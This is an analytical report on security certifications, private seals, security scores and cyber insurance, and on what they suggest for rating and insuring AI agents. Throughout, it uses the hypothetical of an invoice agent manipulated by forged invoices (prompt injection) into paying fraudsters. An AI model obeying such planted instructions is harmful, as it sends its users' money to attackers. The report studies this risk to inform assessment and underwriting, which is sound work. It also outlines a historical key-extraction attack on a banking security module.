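The countries in the Common Criteria eventually concluded that detailed examinations based on design documents brought no benefit. According to Lipner, they switched to narrow specifications of particular security features, with set tests for those features. In March 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems didn't improve security enough to justify their cost.

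A new international agreement that year changed which certificates member countries recognise. The old agreement covered levels 1 to 4. The new one covers evaluations against shared profiles, which international groups write for each type of product, and other evaluations only up to level 2.

The reform made examinations somewhat less thorough so that results would be easier to repeat and compare. It also gave certificates the same weaknesses as AgentDojo and other public benchmarks, because vendors know in advance what the test covers.

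### FIPS 140 and encryption

FIPS 140 is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. Commercial laboratories test the modules, and a programme at NIST reviews the results.

In December 2009 the German security company SySS reported that it could unlock certified USB drives without the password. A program on the user's computer checked the password and then sent the drive an unlock code. iTWire's *NIST-certified secure USB drives easily cracked* (2010) explains that the code was the same for every password, so an attacker could send it directly. The affected drives included certified models from SanDisk and Verbatim.

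Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) quotes NIST's initial finding that the fault seemed to lie in the software that authorised decryption, outside the module NIST had certified. If so, the certificate was accurate but did not protect the data on a lost drive. Schneier, in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, blamed buyers for assuming that a certified device must be secure.

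The IBM 4758, a device that banks used to protect their keys, had a similar gap. It held the highest FIPS 140 rating, with sensors to detect anyone tampering with it, but the evaluation didn't cover the banking software that ran on it. Murdoch and colleagues describe how an attacker could use that software to extract the keys:

1. The software would release a 112-bit key only if it was encrypted with another 112-bit key, because attackers could already break 56-bit keys by trying every possibility.
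2. The attacker had the device generate two 56-bit keys and broke each one separately.
3. The software let the attacker join them into a single 112-bit key, which it then treated as strong.
4. The attacker used this key to export the bank's other keys and decrypt them.

Trying every 112-bit key would take 2¹¹² attempts. Breaking two 56-bit keys separately takes at most 2 × 2⁵⁶, or 2⁵⁷, attempts, which could be done in about two days in 2001.

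#### Patches and queues

A security update can invalidate a FIPS 140 certificate. NIST acknowledges that a patch may change the module or the system around it, so the product no longer matches the version that passed testing. Agencies must then choose between installing the patch and keeping a validated product. An agency that follows the certification rule strictly may leave a known weakness unpatched.

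Reviews have also been slow. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the full process takes 18 to 30 months and costs more than $200,000, with a wait of nearly two years before review begins. The wait may be shorter now. Archer's *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (2026) reports that the programme had spent the past year reducing its backlog, though Archer's company sells these modules and has a reason to sound optimistic. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows that the list of modules going through the process still had 244 entries in July 2026.

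In 2024 the programme shortened the queue by reviewing some modules less rigorously. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* explains that these modules got certificates valid for two years instead of the usual five. This was a reasonable response to the backlog, but buyers could no longer assume that every certified module had been checked as thoroughly.

NIST is also trying to automate parts of the process. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Kent, Fussell and colleagues) attributes the delays partly to the number of modules and partly to vendors releasing new software more often. Automation could help with both, but it wouldn't have caught the USB drives' flaw unless the tests had also covered the password software.

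### FedRAMP and cloud services

FedRAMP, a US programme created in 2011, reviews the security of cloud services so that many agencies can rely on one review. In March 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported on how FedRAMP approved GCC High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data. The report drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

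The Justice Department reviewed Microsoft's GCC High itself and began using it in 2020. FedRAMP then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. FedRAMP spent 480 hours on the review without getting the detail it wanted, and ended the process in October 2023. A new team restarted the review in 2024, examined only two of the many services in GCC High and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High in December 2024, largely because several agencies already depended on it, and attached a warning to agencies.

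Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation, and its representative in the talks complained that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. ProPublica doesn't report any attack that exploited the gaps in the review. But its account shows that FedRAMP lost the practical ability to reject the service because agencies could use it during the review, and by the end too many relied on it. If FedRAMP had banned early use, agencies would have waited almost five years, much as they had waited for certified operating systems.

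Microsoft also hired and paid the firms that assessed GCC High. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two of them, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted they couldn't get the information they needed. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully check. FedRAMP had invited such private warnings because it knew assessors might not want to criticise a client in an official report.

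The Justice Department has also begun to prosecute people accused of misleading the programme. In December 2025 it announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee, who it alleges misrepresented a cloud platform's security and hid its faults from assessors. She pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which said it had reported the matter itself.

FedRAMP announced a reform called 20x in March 2025. It aims to replace much of the written evidence with automated checks that providers run continuously, and to let providers apply without an agency's sponsorship. Continuous checks would address the problem of outdated certificates, but someone would still have to verify the evidence, because the provider produces it. ProPublica found that FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and its smallest budget in a decade, $10 million, while approving services at a record pace. GSA,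 which runs the programme, says FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk, not to decide whether a service is secure enough.

### What the mandates achieved

Certification schemes gave buyers and vendors a common vocabulary. An agency could ask for "C2" without writing its own list of security features, and vendors knew roughly what it meant. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a blog post written for the Orange Book's thirtieth anniversary, calls its classes well thought out but says such fixed packages didn't suit every product. International recognition also saved vendors money, since by 2006, 22 countries accepted a single Common Criteria evaluation at level 4 or below.

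Evaluators found real flaws too. Officials told GAO that almost every product had some, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed software. These reports come from people with a stake in the programme, and vendors could drop a faulty feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. Even so, two or three fixes in a widely used product can protect many customers.

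The mandates probably also influenced what vendors built. Most major vendors had their operating systems evaluated at C2, and the features it required are now common. Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them anyway. A panellist quoted in the National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) said of C2 ratings that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't".

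Government buyers had the most influence when they asked for features that other customers could also use. They couldn't create a market for products in the higher security classes, which most companies found expensive and awkward. Anderson points out that a million government users can't dictate terms to the 500 million people who use Windows and Office. Government requirements may have more influence on AI agents, because private companies also want agents that don't pay forged invoices.

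### A frozen version and a changing agent

A certificate for an AI agent could go out of date much faster than one for an operating system. One of the products Trajectory Labs tested had changed before the results came out. Suppose an invoice agent's model, tools and standing instructions each have a 20% chance of changing in any month. The chance that all three are unchanged is 51% after one month (0.8³) and about 2% after six. An 18-month review would almost certainly end by certifying a version the vendor no longer sells.

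A company usually decides when to upgrade its own operating system, but the vendor of a hosted agent can change the model remotely, so the customer may not know that the certificate has lapsed.

Freezing the agent would keep the certificate valid but could make the agent less secure. According to Anderson, evaluation and accreditation rules forced hospitals to keep their PCs in an obsolete, unsafe setup, and those PCs were used in the first real distributed denial-of-service attack, which flooded a target with traffic from many computers. A company that freezes its invoice agent would similarly miss any improvement in how well newer models resist injection.

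Retesting an agent should be quicker than repeating a traditional evaluation, because much of the delay in the older schemes came from paperwork and waiting for reviewers. A rater can run its existing attacks on a new version without asking the vendor for design documents. Rerunning them would show whether the agent had become worse at resisting them, but finding new weaknesses would still take skilled people and time.

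Checking only what has changed is harder with an agent, though. A patch usually alters a small, known part of a program, so an evaluator can concentrate on that part. A new model may change how the agent responds to any of the attacks, and nobody can list the differences in advance, so the rater has to repeat the whole test.

The comparison with older products works best for showing how untested parts can cause failures. The USB drives and the IBM 4758 failed because of software that the evaluators hadn't examined. An invoice agent with a highly rated model could fail in the same way if its payment tool accepts any account number the model gives it.

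Certification would suit the parts of an agent that change slowly. For example, ordinary software outside the model could block payments to any account that a person hasn't approved. If an evaluator confirmed that the block worked, the result would still hold after the vendor replaced the model. The evaluator would need to check again only if the vendor changed the block or gave the agent another way to send money.

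## Do private seals and security scores predict breaches?

Some private seals and security scores probably do predict breaches, but few studies have compared organisations that have a seal or a good score with those that don't, and fewer have counted breaches. The strongest evidence that they do comes from insurance claims and from a study that forecast security incidents using signals visible from outside a company. In the least favourable result, websites with a particular privacy seal were more likely than other websites to send spam or spread unwanted software.

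These comparisons share a selection problem, because organisations usually choose whether to apply. If the companies that apply are already careful, they will have fewer breaches even if the scheme changes nothing. The seal may still help a buyer find a careful supplier. But a government that makes the seal compulsory may not reduce breaches, because careless companies may get it and stay careless.

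### Privacy seals and adverse selection

TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year to certify their privacy practices and let them display a seal to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with the seal behaved better than others, using SiteAdvisor's data on about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's automated system entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that came back. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman made the same comparison for a rival seal, BBBOnLine.

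| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw the seal should have become slightly more suspicious of the site.

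Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which insurers face when the worst risks buy the most cover. A site that collects email addresses to sell them has more to gain from looking respectable than a famous shop, which gains little from a seal. If the certifier hardly checks, such a site can get the seal easily. One certified site offered "free" gifts, and giving it an email address led to 485 messages a week.

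TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' self-assessments and user complaints. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a site to change anything. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. Its members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006. This trend is less certain than the main result, because Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour.

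When an earlier version of the study came out, TRUSTe (2006) rejected its conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe checked different things. TRUSTe's rules at the time didn't limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could follow them all and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. But the comparison was fair for visitors, who probably took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

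Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, because TRUSTe's members may have run more complicated sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. TRUSTe's members still did worse. The size of the gap is less certain, because the 3.4% for TRUSTe's full list, which includes less popular sites, is much closer to the 2.5% for sites without the seal. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The study measured spam and unwanted software, so it can't show whether certified sites lost more customer data to hackers.

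BBBOnLine's better result could be luck. If its 287 members had been no different from other sites, there would have been about a 7% chance that three or fewer were untrustworthy. A plausible reason for a real difference is that applicants had to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements and could look at the business more closely. The process was slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

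### Payment card scans

Online shops that take card payments have to meet PCI DSS, a security standard maintained by a council that the card companies set up. Most small shops show they comply by filling in a questionnaire and passing a remote scan by a commercial firm. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested these scans by building a shop with 35 known flaws. A remote scan could detect 29 of them, and the council's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those 29 before passing.

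The researchers hired six scanning services, four of them approved by the council. After each scan, they fixed only what the service required and then asked for another scan, until the shop passed. Every service eventually certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The best service found 21 of the 29 flaws and certified the shop with 7 remaining. The worst, which wasn't on the council's approved list, found 7 and certified the shop with 25 remaining, including four it had found.

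None of the six scanning services found the holes in the login pages that would let an attacker send commands to the shop's database. Such holes are hard to find from outside, and the scanners seem to have looked for them, judging by the traffic records. The services that noticed the database was open to the internet and still passed the shop have less excuse, because the rules made an exposed database an automatic failure. Price was also a poor guide to quality. One approved service cost $2,995 a year, and another that used the same scanning system cost $495.

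Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 real shops and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have stopped them from passing. The most common, affecting 63% of the shops, was loading outside programs without checking that nobody had altered them. Only one of the six scanning services had flagged this flaw on the test shop. 14% of the shops sent sensitive information without encryption, which most people would recognise as dangerous.

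The test shop is strong evidence about the scans because the researchers knew exactly which flaws it had. The survey of real shops is weaker evidence. The researchers assumed that the shops had passed a scan, since banks require one, but didn't check. They also had no uncertified shops for comparison, so certified shops could have many flaws and still be safer than the rest. As with TRUSTe, nobody counted breaches. The retailer Target held a PCI certificate when thieves stole 40 million card numbers from it in 2013, but one case can't show whether certified companies have more or fewer breaches than others.

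The questionnaire adds little reassurance. The longest version for shops has 340 questions, and a scanner could check only 31 of the answers. The researchers found no direct legal penalty for answering falsely, although a card company may fine a shop that is found after a breach to have broken the rules.

Much of an invoice agent's security would be equally hard to check from outside. A rater could send the agent forged invoices, but would have to rely on the company to say how many clerks can raise the payment limit.

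### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on how a company protects its customers' data. Software buyers ask for one so often that start-ups sell tools to help companies get one faster. One of these start-ups, Delve, had raised $32 million when a group calling itself DeepDelver accused it of fraud in March 2026.

*Delve*, by a group called DeepDelver, alleged that the company of that name gave customers made-up records of board meetings and security tests, and that its partner auditors signed reports without doing the work. The group said its members were former customers and drew on a leaked spreadsheet. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group alleged that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical.

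Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that independent auditors, not Delve, are responsible for the final opinions, and that what critics call pre-filled evidence was standard templates. Templates could explain much of the similarity, since audit reports describe the same controls in the same formal language, but not identical test results at different companies. Inc. reports that several customers, including the AI coding company Lovable, announced that they were moving to rival platforms.

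Two companies with certificates obtained through Delve soon had serious incidents. Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* reports that malware infected LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models, through another program it depended on. LiteLLM had a SOC 2 report and a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* says Delve had also handled certification for Context AI, which trains AI agents. A security incident at Context AI led to a data breach at Vercel, a large web hosting company.

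These incidents are weak evidence on whether SOC 2 reports predict breaches. Delve had hundreds of customers, so a few would probably have had an incident anyway, and reporters were looking for such cases. Answering the question would require comparing breach rates at similar companies with and without a report, and no published study appears to have done that. If the allegations are true, the fake reports looked much like real ones, so a buyer can't recognise a fake by reading it.

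Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, has joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to offer a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of its kind, but it is too new for anyone to compare the losses of certified and uncertified companies.

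### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations for basic precautions, such as installing updates promptly and limiting who has administrator access. In the standard version, the organisation fills in a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds a technical test.

The evidence in its favour is unusual because it concerns losses. In October 2024 the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said that organisations with the certificate were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. According to CyberSmart (2024), a company that helps organisations get certified, the government's cybersecurity agency had earlier reported that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. Comparing holders of the same policy is better than comparing all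 companies because it removes differences in what the insurance covers.

Selection could still explain part of the gap. The Record reports that just over 31,000 organisations held the certificate in early 2024, out of more than five million that could have applied. A company in the most security-conscious 1% would probably make fewer claims than average with or without a certificate. But selection could explain the whole 92% only if certified organisations were already about one-twelfth as likely to claim as others before they applied. That is possible but seems unlikely, so the precautions themselves probably prevent some losses.

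Some certified companies may also fail to claim after an attack because they forget they have insurance. Many certification providers include a policy with the certificate, often free, so a company may never have shopped for one.

Readers also need the number of claims to judge how precise the percentage is. If one of 1,000 certified companies made an insurance claim, compared with 12 of 1,000 uncertified ones, that would be 92% fewer claims, but the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 44% to almost 100%. With ten times as many companies and claims, the interval would run from about 85% to 96%.

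Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government published, adds survey evidence. According to CyberSmart, 80% of respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. But people who have paid for a certificate have a reason to think well of it, and few of them can know which attacks it prevented.

The government also says that organisations which require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents involving those suppliers. This is better evidence of what a mandate would do, because the suppliers were required to get the certificate by someone else. But a customer strict enough to insist on the certificate probably checks its suppliers in other ways too, which could also explain the difference. The government could measure the certificate's effect much more clearly by offering free certification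 to a random half of a group of small companies and comparing the two halves' insurance claims two years later.

### Scores calculated from the outside

Some companies score other organisations' security without asking them to apply. They scan the parts of a network that anyone on the internet can reach, looking for signs of neglect. This avoids adverse selection, because a badly run company gets a score even if it doesn't want one.

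*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) tested whether 258 measurements of an organisation could forecast security incidents. Some measurements described badly configured equipment, and others tracked how much spam, phishing and hostile scanning came from the organisation's network. Using more than 1,000 public incident reports from mid-2013 to the end of 2014, the researchers trained a program to tell organisations that later reported an incident from those that hadn't. The program flagged 90% of the organisations that had incidents and 10% of the others.

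Even with those figures, most flagged organisations will not have an incident, because incidents are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 companies will report an incident next year. The program would flag 90 of them, along with 990 of the other 9,900. About 8% of the flagged companies would have an incident, compared with about 0.1% of the rest, so the score separates high-risk from low-risk groups very well. It would be useful to someone dealing with thousands of companies, but unfair as the sole reason to reject one supplier.

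The study also relied on incidents that became public, so a company that never noticed a breach, or kept quiet about one, counted as safe. If breaches at large companies are more likely to be reported, the program may partly have learned to recognise large companies.

Two of the researchers, including the senior one, also worked for QuadMetrics, which developed this kind of score. FICO, best known for consumer credit scores, bought QuadMetrics in 2016. Later evidence on commercial scores also comes from parties with a stake in the results. BitSight, one of the best-known sellers, has promoted a 2022 study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan that found a statistically significant link between BitSight's ratings and security incidents. The broker had incident records that academics rarely see, but it also sells advice on cyber risk. A statistically significant link can still be weak, so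 a buyer would need to know how many more incidents the badly rated companies had.

Two scorers can disagree about the same company even if both scan carefully, because each first has to work out which computers belong to the company. If the company sold a subsidiary last year, one scorer may have removed the subsidiary's neglected server from the company's record while the other still counts it. Scorers also choose their own weights, much as the publishers of AI ratings do. A company that gets two very different scores can ask each scorer for the list of computers it scanned and correct any mistakes.

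An outside scan is a less promising way to rate AI agents. It can show that a company neglects its servers, and such a company may well be careless with its agents too. But the scan can't show whether an agent that handles invoices can add a new payee without a person's approval.

### Public tests of security products

The closest precedent for ratings of AI agents is a yearly test of endpoint products, the software that detects intruders on a company's laptops and servers. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, imitates the methods of known hacking groups and records which steps each product detects. Vendors take part voluntarily. MITRE publishes detailed results but doesn't name a winner, so vendors have used the results to declare winners themselves.

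After the 2024 round, Viscusi wrote in *SentinelOne Excels in 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that SentinelOne had "demonstrated its dominance", with 100% detection accuracy across 80 simulated attacks. Palo Alto Networks advertised 100% detection of attack techniques in the two most recent rounds it had entered. Both claims can be true, but they don't help a buyer choose between the two products. They also omit how often each product raises false alarms during ordinary work. A product that flags everything will detect every attack, but it will also give the security team more false alarms than they can handle.

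A Forrester analyst quoted in SecurityWeek says a vendor that claims 100% is probably either showing only its best results or using settings that no real customer would use. Vendors of AI agents could use both tricks too.

Major vendors then began to leave MITRE's evaluations. Techzine counts 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that Microsoft, which had used its results in its marketing, withdrew in June 2025. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted to concentrate on its products, and Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks also cited the work involved.

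That reason is plausible, because each round takes up engineers' time. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* also attributes the departures to vendors' priorities and market conditions. But a vendor that already advertises a 100% score has little to gain from another test and could score lower, especially if the test gets harder. SC Media reports that the 2025 round included MITRE's first cloud scenario and its first test of whether products detect attackers scouting a network.

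The vendors' withdrawals make MITRE's 2025 results less useful, even if the testing was excellent. A company choosing between Microsoft's product and one from CrowdStrike, which took part, could no longer compare how they performed under the same conditions. Nor could it assume that Microsoft's product was worse, since some of the vendors that left had been among the best performers in earlier rounds. Leading AI developers could likewise leave a voluntary rating of AI agents once they have a good score to advertise.

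#### NSS Labs

A tester that buys products itself doesn't have to rely on vendors to volunteer them, but the vendors may sue. In February 2017, CrowdStrike sued to stop NSS Labs, an American company that tested security products, from publishing test results for CrowdStrike's endpoint software. CrowdStrike argued that the test was incomplete and that NSS Labs had broken its terms of use. The court refused to block publication, and NSS Labs released an unfavourable result.

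The two companies settled in 2019. NSS Labs withdrew the result and accepted that the test had been incomplete and that the product's prevention features had not been properly switched on. CrowdStrike's complaint about the test was therefore fair, but by then customers had had two years to act on the result. In 2018 NSS Labs had also sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and an industry standards group, accusing them of conspiring to keep independent testers from examining their products. NSS Labs closed in October 2020.

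Terms of use can also keep researchers from naming the products that test badly. Rahaman and colleagues left out the names of the payment card scanners because some vendors forbid customers to publish test results. A shop owner who reads the study learns that one approved service misses far more than another, but not which one to avoid. If AI vendors put similar terms in their contracts, a company that tested its invoice agent and found a weakness couldn't warn other customers.

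### What separated informative schemes from empty ones

The better schemes checked more than applicants' own claims. BBBOnLine's local branches looked into the business, whereas TRUSTe mostly accepted what applicants said about themselves. Liu and colleagues didn't ask the organisations anything. Cyber Essentials is a partial exception, since its standard version relies on a questionnaire. It may still work because it requires a few specific precautions that stop common attacks, and filling in the form may prompt a company to take them.

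A high failure rate among applicants doesn't prove that a certifier is checking them properly. If 10% of applicants are untrustworthy and the certifier rejects 12% at random, about 10% of those who pass will still be untrustworthy. A more informative test is to give the certifier a product with known faults and count how many it finds, as Rahaman and colleagues did. Somebody could test raters of AI agents this way by submitting an invoice-processing agent with 20 hidden weaknesses under an invented company name. The test would cost little compared with what buyers might lose by trusting a rater that missed most of the weaknesses.

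A careful certifier also has to attract enough customers to stay in business. BBBOnLine's seal was probably more meaningful than TRUSTe's, but it attracted few sites and stopped accepting new ones, while TRUSTe had well over a thousand members. Companies that pay for a seal will tend to prefer the easier one unless their customers can tell the difference, which they can do only if somebody publishes what later happened to certified and uncertified companies. Insurers could do this because they already record claims. AIUC's new certification could allow this comparison for AI agents if the company publishes its claims data, including data on agents that failed certification.

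## Can insurers price agent risk from a score?

A security score can help an insurer set a price, but the price also depends on how often attackers will try, how much each successful attack will cost and whether one attack could hit many customers at once. Insurers already sell policies for AI agents without good answers to these questions. They protect themselves mainly by keeping coverage limits low and excluding some losses. No insurer appears to have publicly reported paying a claim on such a policy.

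### What goes into the price

Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss, where exposure is how much the customer uses the agent. The next three terms adjust it for the agent's design, the customer's industry and the risk that many customers will claim at once.

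An attack success rate mainly helps an insurer estimate the probability of a loss. Suppose an insurer expects a company's invoice agent to receive 50 forged invoices a year, 2% of them to succeed and each success to cost $20,000. The expected loss is $20,000, and with a 20% profit margin and no other adjustments the premium is $25,000. If the true success rate is 4%, the premium should be $50,000. But if the rate is 2% and the company might receive from 10 to 250 forged invoices, the right premium could be from $5,000 to $125,000. An error in the expected number of attacks can therefore affect the premium more than an error in the score.

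Trout and colleagues would estimate the probability of a loss with performance evaluations, which count the agent's failures on realistic work. They would use red teaming (deliberate attempts to break the agent) to find out how bad a loss could get. Red teaming may be more useful to the invoice company's insurer. If testers try everything they can think of and still can't make the agent pay an unapproved account, the insurer has some reason to expect smaller losses, even if it doesn't know how many attacks will come.

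They prefer tests to claims records because agents change so fast that old claims are a poor guide to the current product. Insurers have priced a new technology with little data before. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, and a later study found this was roughly right. A government report at the time had estimated one in 20,000. The insurers had engineers who inspected the plants. But a fraudster whose forged invoices stop working will try a different kind, a problem that engineers assessing the risk of reactor accidents didn't have.

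Records of what agents do could improve the estimate of exposure. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) studies how to turn an agent's observed behaviour, its setting and its customers' exposure into the loss figures that an insurance contract needs. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get usage data from the companies that supply the models, including how often an agent makes payments and how often the supplier's safeguards block a request. The count of blocked requests would give a rough first estimate of the number of attacks, which insurers lack. Customers would have to let an insurer see how they use their agents, and some will refuse.

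### When one attack hits every customer

Suppose 1,000 companies insure their invoice agents, and each has a 1% chance of a loss in any year. The insurer should expect an average of ten losses a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how much the total varies from year to year, is about 3. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same model, and the only danger is a single attack that has a 1% chance of appearing in a given year and hits all of them. The average is still ten, but the standard deviation is about 100, because all 1,000 companies claim in about one year out of 100 and none claim in the rest.

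For cases in between, the formula is

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

where n is the number of customers, p is each one's chance of a loss, and r is the correlation between any two customers' losses.

| Correlation (r) | Average losses | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between customers' losses more than triples the standard deviation, and adding customers doesn't solve the problem. With 10,000 customers, the average is 100, and the standard deviation is about 10 if losses are independent but about 100 if the correlation is 0.01.

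This affects the price because an insurer has to hold enough money to cover a bad year. Suppose each loss costs $100,000 and the insurer wants to survive all but the worst year in 250. With 1,000 customers and independent losses, it needs about $1.9 million, enough for 19 claims. With the shared attack, it needs $100 million, enough for all 1,000 customers to claim. If investors want a 10% return on the money held beyond the $1 million of expected losses, that adds $90 to each customer's premium if losses are independent and $9,900 if the attack is shared. The agents could have the same attack success rate in both cases.

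Real agents are somewhere between these extremes. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks which beat a robust model often work on other models too, so an insurer can't fully protect itself by spreading its customers across several models. But these transfer rates don't measure how correlated the losses would be, because an attacker still has to reach each company. Nguyen and colleagues also found that most successful attacks failed when replayed in a different harness.

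Trout and colleagues say that attacks that could disrupt agents everywhere have so far appeared only in researchers' demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss. Developers often patch such weaknesses quickly, and most application developers keep a second model provider as a backup. A backup helps when a model stops working, but it does little when the model is paying forged invoices and nobody knows to switch. Customers can also share a weakness through a product built around the model. For example, one flaw that could leak customer records affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.

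To estimate the correlation, an insurer would need to know which attacks succeed against which models, which an overall success rate doesn't show. The insurer would also need a list of the models and products its customers use. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents depend on the same few providers.

For now, insurers rely on low coverage limits and on excluding losses caused by the companies that supply the models. Such an exclusion could remove much of the cover the invoice company thinks it has bought. If the agent obeys a forged invoice, the company might call it an attack while the insurer blames a defect in the model. Trout and colleagues suggest that claims staff could settle such disputes by running the same prompts on the model without the customer's software around it. If the model still tried to pay the fraudster, the insurer might attribute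 the loss to the model's supplier and pay nothing.

### What ordinary policies exclude

Most insurance coverage of AI agents is unintended. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk as of March 2026 was in policies that don't mention AI, such as cyber and professional liability policies. Insurers haven't charged for this risk, and customers can't be sure their claims will be paid. Rosanes warns in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (2026) that disputes may already be forming.

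Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, has drafted generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The exclusions took effect in January 2026. Their definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", an association of insurance agents. That describes practically every agent built on a language model.

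The exclusion is optional for insurers, and Jones Day (2026), a law firm, points out that cyber or property policies may still cover some losses involving AI. The exclusion may not make much difference to the invoice company, because general liability insurance mainly covers harm to other people. The company would claim on its cyber or crime policy for money sent to a fraudster.

Several US insurers, including WR Berkley and Cincinnati Financial, have filed exclusions of their own. Regulators had approved more than 80% of such forms by the time Trout and colleagues wrote. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that filings were increasing, but that it might not be clear how widely insurers were applying the exclusions until customers renewed their policies.

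Cyber policies are changing too, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Cyber insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack, but a forged invoice is hard to classify because nobody breaks in and the agent uses its own valid access to send money to the wrong account.

British insurers have been somewhat more willing to put AI cover in writing. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some are adding it to their main commercial policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026, following a similar move by Beazley. That cover wouldn't help a company whose agent had paid a fraudster. In November, the head of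 the International Underwriting Association was still writing about gaps in existing cover (Jones, 2026, *How AI is testing insurance cover and claims handling*).

### Policies written for AI

Companies can also buy AI-specific insurance, either as an addition to existing cover or on its own. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits at $50 million and describe the products as expensive and often narrow. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re, a large reinsurer, expects demand to grow as companies try to buy back the cover that the new exclusions remove. Some insurers also offer warranty-like guarantees of an AI system's performance, but Trout and colleagues expect these to become a smaller part of the market.

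Armilla sells AI liability insurance underwritten by Chaucer, an insurer at Lloyd's of London. The policy described in Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* covers a mistake only if the insurer judges that the AI performed worse than it did at the start. For example, it could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

If an insurer applied this rule to attacks, the starting security score would become a term of the contract. Suppose an agent paid 5% of forged invoices when the policy began, and the rate was still 5% when it paid a fraudster. It would have performed as expected, so the company couldn't claim. A small decline in security would also be hard to prove, because chance alone can shift the result of a small test by a few percentage points.

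A later version of Armilla's policy is broader. FF News reports that it covers data leaks, breaches of AI regulations, failures of AI agents and financial losses that a model's errors cause to third parties. A company worried about forged invoices would need to check whether the policy also covers money stolen from the company itself.

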